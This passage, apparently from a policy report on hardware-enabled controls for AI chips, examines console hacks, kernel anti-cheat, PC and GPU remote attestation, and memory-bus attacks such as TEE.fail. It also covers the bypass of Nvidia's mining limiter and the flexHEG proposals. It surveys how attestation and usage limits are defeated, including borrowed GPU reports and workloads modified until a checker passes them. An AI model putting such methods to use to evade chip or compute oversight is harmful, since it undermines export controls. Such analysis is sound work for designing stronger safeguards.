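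Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that each of the two disturbances worked about 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that both work in one attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but a machine can restart the console and try again all night. Success takes 10,000 attempts on average, or 2 hours and 47 minutes at one attempt a second. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts (just under two hours) and 95% after about 30,000 (a little over eight hours).

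A chip designer can therefore gain a lot by limiting retries. If the chip waited a minute after every failed start, the same attack would take a week on average. If it disabled itself permanently after 100 failures, the attack would work on only about 1% of chips and destroy the rest. But the designer would have to be sure that an honest customer's faulty power supply could not cause 100 failed starts.

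These odds apply only after an attacker has found the right timing, which took far longer. According to Semiconductor Engineering, reaching a reliable setting requires millions of trial runs, and one million runs at one per second would take 12 days. Gaasedelen also built custom instruments to observe a chip that Microsoft had designed to reveal almost nothing. Before any of this, somebody had to read the Boot ROM's contents from microscope images of the silicon.

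Each further console could cost much less to attack. Hearn thinks someone could turn the method into a modchip, a small circuit that an owner solders into the console, although startup might take a while. The owner would have to repeat the attack at every startup, which is a serious nuisance for someone who wants to play for an hour but a minor one for a machine that runs for months without restarting.

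### Why the Xbox One lasted so long

The difficulty of Gaasedelen's attack is good evidence that the design is strong. The attack on the Xbox One needed two well-timed disturbances, even with some of the console's defences switched off, whereas the Xbox 360 could be broken with one.

The PlayStation 4 went on sale the same month as the Xbox One. Prado knows of no widely documented public break of its hardware root of trust either, so the Xbox One's hardware was not unique in lasting more than a decade. The two consoles differed more in software. Hackers published several attacks that took over the PlayStation 4's kernel, while a comparable public attack on the Xbox One came only in 2024 and worked inside the part of the system that runs apps. One of the people who worked on it says in crtasm's thread that they would not call it a proper hack, because it did not compromise the more privileged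 system underneath. Others later used the access it gave them to copy decrypted games.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists a legitimate way to run their own software on a retail Xbox One by letting anyone register as a developer. A commenter recalls a Microsoft developer saying this was meant to separate people who write their own programs from pirates, who would otherwise benefit from the hobbyists' work. The developer mode probably helped, but Microsoft introduced it in 2016, so it can't explain the console's security in the first two years or so. Some hobbyists still wanted a full break because programs in developer mode get less memory, users must provide a government identity document, and consoles that Microsoft has banned can't use it.

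Another commenter argues that nobody cared enough to break the Xbox One because almost all its games were available on PC, where copying them was easier. Others name only a few exclusive games, such as Halo 5. The argument fits the contrast with Sony and Nintendo, whose exclusive games gave pirates a stronger reason to attack their consoles. But someone replies that the Xbox One sold well and that breaking it would have brought a hacker considerable prestige. Gaasedelen's work supports that reply, since he put much effort into a console that Microsoft had stopped making years earlier.

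We cannot tell from the record which explanation matters more, because nobody knows how many skilled people tried and gave up. Chen's ten-game rule suggests that they worked together. The design raised the cost of a break, while the developer mode and PC versions reduced what anyone could gain from one. The 12 years therefore cannot be credited to the design alone, and the same design might have been broken much sooner if it had protected something worth thousands of dollars per device.

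### Bans and online checks

Most console breaks let people run unapproved software but didn't get it past the maker's servers. In September 2026, while hackers were preparing a PlayStation 5 jailbreak, Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, advised owners who wanted it to take their consoles offline and avoid updates. A jailbroken PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network. Prado thinks this loss outweighs any benefit for people who value online play, and says console makers added such restrictions because they had learned that technical protections alone were not enough.

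Some modified Xbox 360 consoles could get online. Their owners had changed only the disc drive's software, so that it accepted copied games. Many of them played on Xbox Live until Microsoft banned a large number of consoles in November 2009. Some owners of banned consoles later returned with an identity copied from another Xbox 360, which is the console equivalent of using a stolen attestation key.

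Nintendo acted faster with the Switch 2. Within weeks of its launch in June 2025, owners who had used a cartridge that can hold copied games reported that Nintendo had cut their consoles off from its online services. Nintendo's user agreement also allows it to disable a modified console completely, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*.

Neither company appears to have published how many consoles these bans covered. The bans are good evidence that a manufacturer can identify individual devices and refuse to serve them, but they do not show what share of modified consoles it catches. A console that never goes online will not appear in the manufacturer's data.

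The 2013 Xbox One is a harder case for a verifier. Hearn argues that an attacker who controls the Boot ROM can hide altered software from remote checks, but that Microsoft can still see that the console is a 2013 model. Microsoft could therefore apply extra checks to that model or refuse it entirely, which would also shut out honest owners. Hearn expects the attacker would have to keep adapting to new checks. No public account shows a console compromised in this way getting past Xbox Live's checks.

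## Checking the record: kernel anti-cheat

Console makers design the hardware they have to defend, but PC game publishers have to defend games running on machines that other companies built and players own. Publishers of online shooters nevertheless inspect these machines closely, and Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, now uses remote attestation on its players' PCs. Cheat sellers advertise their prices openly, so there is better data on the price of a bypass for PC games than for phones or consoles.

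### Why anti-cheat moved into the kernel

Most cheats for online shooters are wallhacks, which show where opponents are hiding, or aimbots, which aim for the player. Both usually work by reading the game's memory, which holds every opponent's position.

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs permission to read another's. The kernel and device drivers run in kernel mode, with far fewer restrictions. A cheat in kernel mode can read the game's memory. It can also hide from an anti-cheat program in user mode, because that program relies on the kernel for the list of what is running and cannot verify it.

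Windows accepts a driver only if it has an approved signature, which cheat makers generally cannot get. They got around this by installing a legitimate, signed driver with a known flaw and using the flaw to load their own code into the kernel. Anti-cheat companies can get their drivers signed, so they moved into the kernel too.

Kernel anti-cheat typically hashes the game's files, looks for programs interfering with the game, and blocks drivers with known flaws. It also searches the kernel's memory for code that does not belong to any properly loaded driver. Many systems record the serial numbers of the PC's components so the publisher can ban a machine as well as an account.

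Collins and colleagues point out that cheat sellers need a product that thousands of customers can install on ordinary Windows, so a cheat that depends on a modified operating system is impractical. A smuggling network would not have this handicap, because an organisation with its own engineers could modify whatever it liked on its own machines.

### Why the kernel was not enough

An anti-cheat driver that starts with the game may miss a cheat already in the kernel, because code that loads earlier can alter code that loads later and so hide from it. Riot Games therefore loads Vanguard, the anti-cheat system for its shooter Valorant, when Windows starts and keeps it running even when no one is playing.

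FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, does the same. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) cites an evaluation of four anti-cheat systems that found FACEIT's and Vanguard similar to rootkits, malware that hides deep in the operating system. Both load at startup, protect themselves aggressively, scan drivers and other programs, and continuously log hardware identifiers. They also require players to turn on Secure Boot or certain hypervisor settings.

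Other publishers chose a less intrusive design. Activision says its RICOCHET driver runs only while a protected Call of Duty game is open. The kernel system from Electronic Arts (EA), now called Javelin, also started with the game when Collins and colleagues tested it in Battlefield 2042. Both companies have since added requirements for how the PC boots. EA's Battlefield 6 needs Secure Boot, according to Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta* (2025).

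Secure Boot keeps unapproved code from loading before the anti-cheat driver, and the TPM lets a remote server confirm that Secure Boot was on. The TPM also provides an identifier that is harder to fake than a serial number, which the publisher can use to recognize a banned PC.

Neither feature controls what an expansion card does. Some cards can read a PC's memory without going through the processor or Windows, a method called direct memory access (DMA). The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that protects against this by limiting which areas of memory each device can reach. Riot therefore wants the IOMMU working from the moment the PC starts.

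Each step gives the game company more access to the player's machine. Collins, Muench and Chothia showed in *Watching the Watchers* (Black Hat 2025) that Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against kernel changes so that it can set traps for hidden code. The player has to trust Riot's driver in place of a Microsoft safeguard. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis arguing that European privacy law generally requires anti-cheat to have a player's informed consent to scan beyond the game. A company that trains AI models on confidential data would probably object more strongly than a gamer if a chip supplier wanted similar access.

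### What 80 cheat-selling sites revealed

The best historical measurement comes from a 2024 paper by Collins and colleagues, who examined 80 sites selling cheats, mostly in Europe and North America, and found cheats for all 11 of the popular shooters they studied. Customers paid $10 to $240 a month, often by credit card. Many sites had customer reviews and a page showing which cheats were working.

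Few sales records were available, so the researchers estimated each site's revenue from its web traffic:

monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visits that end in a purchase

They took the last figure to be between 0.7% and 4%, a standard range for online shops. This gave 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month across the 80 sites and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The low and high estimates both assume about 4.3 million visits a month, so the nearly sixfold difference between them comes entirely from the assumed purchase rate.

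A lawsuit provides one check on the model. The game company Bungie subpoenaed payment records, which show that one site sold 5,848 cheats for Bungie's game Destiny 2 in 19 months, 58% more than the top of the model's range. The estimate also leaves out free cheats, forum sales, and sites in Asia, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

The researchers then tested the anti-cheat systems. Between September and December 2023 they ran 14 experiments on each game, most of which imitated a technique that cheats use, and ranked the games by how well their defences responded. They also monitored nine sellers' status pages for 37 days to see how often cheats were working.

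| Game | Anti-cheat system | Where it runs | Strength rank (1.1 is strongest) | Average time cheats were working | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Vanguard | Kernel, from startup | 1.1 | 50.0% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye | Kernel | 1.2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | EA's system | Kernel | 2.1 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | BattlEye | Kernel | 2.2 | 83.3% | 16 |
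| The Finals | Easy Anti-Cheat | Kernel | 2.3 | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | Blizzard's system | User mode | 2.4 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Easy Anti-Cheat | Kernel | 2.5 | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | RICOCHET | Kernel | 2.6 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Valve Anti-Cheat | User mode | 3.1 | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | Valve Anti-Cheat | User mode | 3.1 | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | FairFight | Mainly on the server | 3.2 | 98.0% | 3 |

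A kernel driver did not guarantee a high rank. RICOCHET has a kernel driver but detected none of the kernel-level tests. Overwatch 2 ranked above two games with kernel drivers without using one itself, partly because it banned players for lesser offences.

### What the correlation can and cannot show

Collins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.948 between the strength of a game's defences and the average price of cheats for it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation between the strength of defences and the time cheats were working was −0.765, so cheats for better-defended games were generally down for more of the time.

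The sample is small, at eleven games. If these were independent, random cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would be roughly 0.81 to 0.99 for price and −0.94 to −0.31 for working time. However, several games share an anti-cheat system, so they are not fully independent. Price differences between sites obscured the pattern when the researchers counted each cheat separately, so they used each game's average price. The 0.948 correlation is therefore a poor guide to what one buyer at one site would pay.

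The result for working time depends heavily on the games with the strongest and weakest defences. Among the six games in the middle of the table, cheats tended to work more of the time against stronger defences. Cheats for Battlefield 2042, the best defended of the six, worked 87.7% of the time, and those for Warzone, the worst defended, worked 72.4%. Small differences in the strength of a defence did not reliably predict how often cheats worked.

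A correlation also cannot show that stronger defences caused the higher prices. The researchers think they did, because cheats for harder targets cost more to develop. But players of some games may care more about winning, which would make them willing to pay more for cheats and give the publisher more reason to spend on security. The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.101). That counts against popularity as the explanation, but the number of players does not measure how much they will pay.

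Timing gives somewhat better evidence of cause. Half the monitored cheats for The Finals stopped working within a day of one update to the game. Another update a few days later included changes to the anti-cheat policy, after which five cheats went offline for two to seven days. The updates probably broke the cheats, but the sellers repaired them within a week.

The averages also understate what a determined buyer could get, because at least one cheat worked for the whole 37 days in every game except Rainbow Six Siege. Valorant's defences made cheating more expensive and less convenient, but someone willing to pay and to change suppliers could have cheated every day. The study did not measure how many players cheat, so it cannot show whether strong defences reduce that number.

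The 2025 conference update added more about defences than about the market. It put the number of people using cheats from these sites at roughly 174,000 at any time, the top of the earlier range, and repeated the 50% and 86.2% working times. The new material included a defence that gives each player a differently arranged copy of the game and changes it regularly. A cheat written for one copy then fails on others unless its maker does much harder work. This reduces the risk of a class break, which is useful for any product that ships in large numbers.

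Collins and colleagues expect the next contest to take place in the hypervisor. They also found that anti-cheat companies block some flawed drivers faster than conventional security products do, even when ransomware groups are using the same drivers. Facing an active commercial opponent seems to have made these companies faster.

### Attestation through Microsoft Azure

In 2024 Collins and colleagues observed that anti-cheat systems did not use trusted hardware, because requiring it would restrict who could play. Activision accepted that restriction a year later, when it announced in a September 2025 Call of Duty notice that PC players would need a TPM and Secure Boot for the Black Ops 7 beta in October. According to Activision's *Ready for Launch*, the full release on 14 November would also require them, together with remote attestation. The Season 01 update extended the TPM and Secure Boot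 requirement to Warzone in December.

Microsoft and Activision divide the verifier's work, with Microsoft's Azure servers checking the evidence from the PC and Activision deciding which matches the player can join. The boot record covers only startup. After that, the RICOCHET driver watches for cheats on the running machine. This arrangement does not by itself prevent a relay through a clean PC.

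In June 2026, Call of Duty's Season 04 update put PCs that fail attestation into a separate matchmaking pool. Players in that pool can play only one Black Ops 7 mode, Nuketown 24/7, and one Warzone mode, Battle Royale Casual. They cannot be matched with console players or with players whose PCs passed, and a group fails if any member does. Activision said the pool is too small to fill matches in more modes.

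The update also suggests that the November requirement had gaps. Activision had said that nobody could play on PC without a TPM and Secure Boot, yet seven months later it needed a pool for PCs with these features off. A compulsory check may therefore have exceptions known only to the company running it.

### Honest PCs that fail

Some PCs fail attestation because of faulty hardware or firmware, according to the Season 04 update. Certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during the check, which the owner has to fix by updating the PC's firmware. Before the beta, the motherboard makers ASUS and MSI had to release new firmware so that some of their customers could start the game, according to Windows Central.

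Activision reports such faults to the manufacturers but cannot repair them. A player who has done nothing wrong may therefore have to wait for a manufacturer that has no part in the dispute to fix the fault. Activision also warns that an incorrect firmware change can damage a PC and says it is not responsible if that happens. It later offered a program, the Secure Attestation Wizard, to help players find the right settings.

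Activision does not appear to have published how many honest players' PCs fail the check. The small pool is weak evidence that the number is low, because people whose PCs failed may have stopped playing or switched to a console. Putting a player in a separate pool is a mild penalty for a false alarm. Stopping an AI chip partway through a long training run would be far more disruptive, so an error rate that is tolerable in a game might be unacceptable in a data centre.

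RICOCHET's other detections make mistakes too. *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban* (Parreno, 2026) describes how the system banned FormaL, a professional player, during the Modern Warfare 4 beta. After his team complained publicly, Activision reversed the ban and blamed an overlap between two detections. Parreno doubts that a player without an audience would have received the same attention.

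### What Activision's figures count

During the first two days of the Black Ops 7 beta, Activision said it had stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in and that fewer than 1% of cheating attempts had reached a match. Pure Xbox's *Activision Lays Into Black Ops 7 Hackers* (2025) reproduces the statement.

The 97% can only be a share of the cheaters Activision detected, and Insider Gaming's *Activision Claims 97% of Black Ops 7 Cheaters Were ‘Stopped’* interprets it that way. If RICOCHET detected 90% of all cheaters, it stopped about 87% of all cheaters within half an hour, and if it detected 10%, it stopped 9.7%. Activision has not published the share it detected and probably does not know it.

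The 1% has a different denominator because it counts attempts, not people. Someone who fails to start a cheat 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth adds 99 blocked attempts and still gets into a match. This may explain why Activision also reported, in *Ready for Launch*, that the median time to detect a cheater was just under three matches. If 99% of cheaters had never reached a match, the median would have been zero.

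By the end of the beta, Activision said, nearly 99% of matches had been free of cheaters. Even if this is exactly right, many players would still have met one. Someone who played 50 matches, each with a 1% chance of containing a cheater, would have a 39% chance of meeting at least one:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The share of matches with a cheater also depends on how many players are in each match. If 1% of 12-player matches contain one cheater each, about one player in 1,200 is cheating. If the same share of players cheated in 100-player matches, about 8% of those matches would have a cheater. Activision (2026) said in February that it had kept the "vast majority" of Black Ops 7 and Warzone matches free of cheaters since launch, which would be true whether 1% or 8% of matches had one.

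Player reports confirm that the requirements did not stop all cheating. *Black Ops 7 Beta Already Targeted by Cheaters* (Lara, 2025) described videos, posted by players by 3 October, of wallhacks and automatic aiming in the beta, even though it required a TPM and Secure Boot. The videos do not show that anyone had defeated either feature, because a cheat can load after an approved boot. In its *Call of Duty* coverage, The A.V. Club sensibly warned against judging the system on the beta's first few hours.

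Later totals have the same problem as the beta figures. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* coverage reported more than 263,000 bans in 2026 before the year was over. That figure shows that Activision is enforcing its rules, but not what share of cheaters it catches. Activision puts the size of the cheating industry at $8.5 billion, an estimate that CriticalPixel's *Activision Cites $8.5B Cheat Economy in Ricochet Post* (2026) attributes to another company, Intorqa. It is more than 100 times the top of Collins and colleagues' range, so the two estimates almost certainly measure different things.

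Nobody appears to have published independent data from 2026 on how many Call of Duty players cheat or what the attestation requirement changed. Even Activision would find the requirement's effect hard to isolate, because it introduced new aimbot detection and faster bans at the same time and was also taking legal action against cheat sellers. Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play*, reports that Activision had sent 80 legal demands and disrupted more than 375 resellers by August, and that 30 cheat vendors had closed. Windows Central notes that some earlier recipients of such demands simply changed their names.

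Collins and colleagues' method could provide part of the missing evidence. Researchers could compare the price and working time of Warzone cheats before and after the December 2025 requirement, using games without a new requirement as a control.

### Cheats that attestation does not see

A DMA cheat uses a plug-in card to read the game's memory and typically sends the data to a second computer, which works out where the opponents are. This can leave the gaming PC's software unaltered, so the PC can pass attestation without faking anything. RICOCHET and other systems look for suspicious cards, but Collins and colleagues explain that cheat makers disguise theirs as ordinary parts such as network cards. Riot calls DMA the most effective and most expensive form of cheating of recent years.

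The IOMMU should block these cards, but in 2025 Riot Games found that on many PCs it was not working during startup. In a disclosure that Sheep Esports dates to 18 December, Riot said the firmware on some motherboards reported that memory protection was on when the firmware had failed to start it properly. For a few seconds before Windows or Vanguard loaded, a card could insert code into the PC's memory. Riot said the flaw would have defeated all existing defences against DMA cheats had it gone unnoticed.

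This is the same kind of failure as the phone bootloader falsely reporting that it is locked. A revocation list can't help, because nobody has stolen a key.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) lists ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock as affected. The manufacturers learned of the flaw on 14 August, about four months before it became public. ASUS had affected boards for 13 Intel chipsets. As of 22 December, the center did not know whether Dell, HP and Lenovo products were affected. It added that the IOMMU also separates customers from one another on cloud servers, so the flaw could matter beyond games.

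Each owner has to install the update. On ASUS boards, they must also change a setting afterwards, because the update alone does not turn on full protection. Riot could require players to do this, because Vanguard can block Valorant from starting until they have updated. Riot first applied this restriction to players whose PCs behaved suspiciously or had settings similar to known cheaters', and said it was considering extending it to everyone in the highest ranks. It acknowledged that a restriction did not necessarily mean it suspected the player of cheating.

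Some cheating devices, such as the Cronus Zen and XIM Matrix, never touch the game's memory. They change the signals from a player's controller, for example to cancel a gun's recoil. They work on every platform, including consoles, according to GamesBeat's *Call of Duty beefs up Ricochet anti-cheat to detect unapproved devices*. Attestation cannot detect them, because the console or PC is genuine and unmodified. Activision has to infer their use from play that seems too precise for a person.

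Activision says nearly two-thirds of players temporarily banned for using these devices played without them when they returned. Mainstream shops sell the devices, so some players may not have known they were prohibited, and a warning would be enough for them. But the figure covers only people whom Activision caught once, and some may have learned to avoid detection.

Activision added server culling to Modern Warfare 4, which came out in October 2026, as a defence against wallhacks that does not depend on the state of the player's PC. The game's server does not send an opponent's position until the player should be able to see them. A wallhack then has no hidden opponents to reveal, whether it runs in the kernel or on a second computer. In the ratings that Alangari and Alharbi reproduce, designs that do not rely on trusting the player's machine score four out of four for resistance to tampering,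 compared with three for kernel drivers, but score worse on performance because the server has to do more work. Server culling cannot stop an aimbot from aiming at an opponent who is already in view, because the player's PC needs that opponent's position to draw the picture.

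## Checking the record: AI servers and graphics chips

Export-controlled chips already contain some attestation hardware. Since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia has sold data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) that can prove to a remote verifier their identity and which firmware they are running. Nvidia offers this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep a customer's data secret while someone else's server processes it.

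### How an Nvidia GPU identifies itself

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by monitoring the traffic between an H100 and its driver and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. By their account, attestation works as follows.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip.
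2. At startup, the GPU runs its Boot ROM and then firmware that Nvidia has signed. It combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root key, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurements and details that identify its firmware and driver versions.
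5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.

Most PC manufacturers publish no such values. Nvidia does, which spares its customers much of the PC's measurement problem.

A customer can send the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service or run a verifier locally. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the service. Intel sells a competing verifier that can check a GPU without sending the evidence to Nvidia, but it still gets the reference values and revocation data from Nvidia, so relying on Nvidia is hard to avoid, whoever runs the verifier.

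A regulator might find it convenient that, under the terms for the research and development version of the service, Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and information that identifies the GPU. An IP address is a poor guide to location because the customer can route the connection through another country. But Nvidia can evidently link a particular chip to a particular connection, at least for customers who choose to use the service.

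### Why the GPU depends on another company's processor

An Nvidia GPU cannot provide confidential computing on its own. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's software can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

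The processor signs one statement about the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs another about itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a verifier checks both statements, and the GPU releases the session keys only if both are valid. Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs. With the previous generation, Hopper, Gu and colleagues could protect only one H100 at a time on their server, which would be of little use for training a large model.

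The software that requests the GPU's report runs on the main processor. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore undermine the check on the GPU without attacking the GPU itself.

Nvidia's secrecy makes the rest hard for outsiders to assess. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in confidential mode and found 1,042 that still returned values to the untrusted host. Nvidia does not document these addresses, so the researchers could not tell whether they mattered. They also found that the host could read some details of the commands passing between the driver and the GPU, though not the commands' contents.

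### A protection for customers

Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the purpose of these environments is to keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. The customer wants the check and can enforce it by withholding data from a server that fails it.

A company that runs its own models on its own GPUs needs no such protection, and the GPUs will still work with confidential computing off. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a trusted execution environment can provide evidence of what software a developer ran in it but cannot stop the developer from running something else. Confidential computing is therefore good evidence that AI chips can support attestation, but not that they can restrain an unwilling owner.

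### Three cheap attacks on servers

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that GPU attestation depends on: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bypass | Protected memory read or altered | Attestation key copied | Attestation keys copied; GPU report borrowed from another machine |
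| Time to this break | About four and a half years from the first affected Intel server chips | About four and a half years | Under three years |
| Cost | Under €50 for the device | Under $1,000, then under 45 minutes | Under $1,000, then 3 to 15 minutes |
| Reach | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory; attestation for Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 |
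| Repair | No software or firmware fix | No fix for the memory encryption in existing chips | No fix for the memory encryption in existing chips |
| Visibility to the verifier | The attack leaves no trace | Forged statements pass Intel's standard check | Forged statements receive Intel's highest rating |

The €50 figure comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack can compromise remote attestation and let a dishonest cloud provider insert hidden code into a customer's workload. The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a network on this hardware. The post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin,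 2025) gives three minutes.

*TEE.fail* matters most for AI chips. In it, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the keys behind Intel's attestation from a fully updated server. Anyone with such a key can make another computer pass as a protected Intel server, even if it has another company's processor. The researchers then passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no protection on the GPU.

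They did this without extracting a key from the GPU. According to Goodin, Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attackers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. This is the cuckoo attack that Parno described in 2008. It is serious for a customer who wants to know where their data is going. It is less useful to a smuggler who needs a chip in China to appear to be in Malaysia, because the smuggler would still need either the GPU's key or a genuine GPU near the verifier's server.

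The attack on memory would also be harder to repeat on the GPU itself, because an H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor rather than on a removable module. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the connections between them would be technically difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip. However, Nvidia excludes such attacks from those it promises to resist.

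Chuang and colleagues also showed that estimates of an attack's cost can be far too high. They spent no more than about $1,000 on secondhand parts to read a server's memory traffic, while earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The Commerce Department's estimate under the Chip Security Act could be too high by a similar factor if it relied on what a laboratory paid for its equipment.

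### Why servers were easier to attack than PCs

Intel originally put SGX in PCs, partly to stop owners from copying high-definition video. Goodin reports that this version encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, which was little enough for a strong form of encryption that turns the same data into different encrypted text each time. Servers may need to encrypt terabytes, so the chip makers chose a faster form that always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same encrypted text. All three attacks exploit this weakness.

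Intel therefore gave a cheap PC stronger memory encryption than a server worth many times as much. It chose the weaker server encryption for performance, but the weakness was probably easier to accept because the server was supposed to be in a guarded building, whereas a PC's owner might be the attacker. That reasoning no longer holds when server protections are reused against the server's owner, who is then the potential attacker.

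A rough calculation by Petrie and Aarne shows why encryption at this scale is expensive. They estimate that strong encryption with a check against tampering takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second with its memory and perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so encrypting all that traffic would use

(3 × 10^12 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.11

or 11% of its computing power. Encrypting only the fast links to other GPUs would use about 3%. Dedicated circuits could reduce the burden, but they take up space on the chip.

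### What the manufacturers promised and repaired

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat models, the sets of attackers they design their products to resist. Intel said in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of owning a server.

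Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. Goodin had found material in which Nvidia claimed broader protection, against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A regulator who relied on that claim would have overestimated the product's security.

Manufacturers can sometimes release an update that blocks a physical attack they never promised to resist. In August 2026, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD considered the attack out of scope, but it had already released updates for five generations or variants of its main server line between November and December 2025. Intel, however, has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its existing chips, and Chuang and colleagues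 expect attacks on the memory connection to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

Some new attacks work without physical access. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 on Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports by changing how a server starts. AMD does promise to protect against malicious hosts.

Users of these systems have responded mainly by asking who has the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join, beyond requiring a valid attestation, or began to do so. Intel has also specified a way for a server's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the post says Intel had not released the tools for it. Like *Proof of Cloud*, this method relies on the operator, so it would not help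 an export official who suspects the operator of smuggling.

### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has also tried to restrict what owners could compute. In early 2021 it could not make enough gaming cards, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It therefore designed the GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It sold separate cards for miners. Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware checked one another through a secure handshake, so changing the driver alone would not remove the limit.

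Nvidia itself broke the limit within three weeks, when it released a test driver in March that accidentally contained internal code for switching the limiter off in some configurations. It withdrew the driver but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. From May it sold revised cards that required a newer driver, and it extended the limiter to several more powerful models.

In August 2021, about six months after the first card's launch, the developers of the mining program NBMiner found a way to restore roughly 70% of full speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the launch, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Miners only had to install a program, without opening the card or buying equipment, so each additional bypass cost almost nothing.

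Even the partial bypass weakened the limiter's economic effect considerably. A miner needed two cards to do the work of one unrestricted card at half speed, but only about 1.4 (1/0.7) at 70%. The full bypass came only four months before the limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. Going by these dates, the limiter delayed miners for much of the period that mattered, but nobody can tell from them how many cards it left for gamers.

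The limiter shows a problem that could affect any rule that depends on recognising a forbidden workload. People trying to defeat it could change their program and measure the speed until they found a version that ran faster. Petrie and Aarne expect the same problem with automatic checks on AI training, because an owner who does not need to hide could keep modifying a prohibited workload until the check classified it as permitted. An operating licence that limits all computation does not have to distinguish between workloads, but the owner can still attack the firmware that enforces it.

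### Designs for stronger hardware

Several proposals respond to these weaknesses by adding hardware that existing GPUs lack. The most ambitious is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British government research funder, and described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and enforces rules on its use, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

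In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor could encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, and block the AI chip if its owner broke a rule. Its designers want it to be small and open-source so that governments that distrust one another could inspect it. An existing accelerator is far too complex for such inspection, and its manufacturer would not want to publish the design.

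The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. One way to protect a board is to enclose it in a mesh of fine conductors and continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Another is to send radio signals inside the enclosure and look for changes in how they bounce back.

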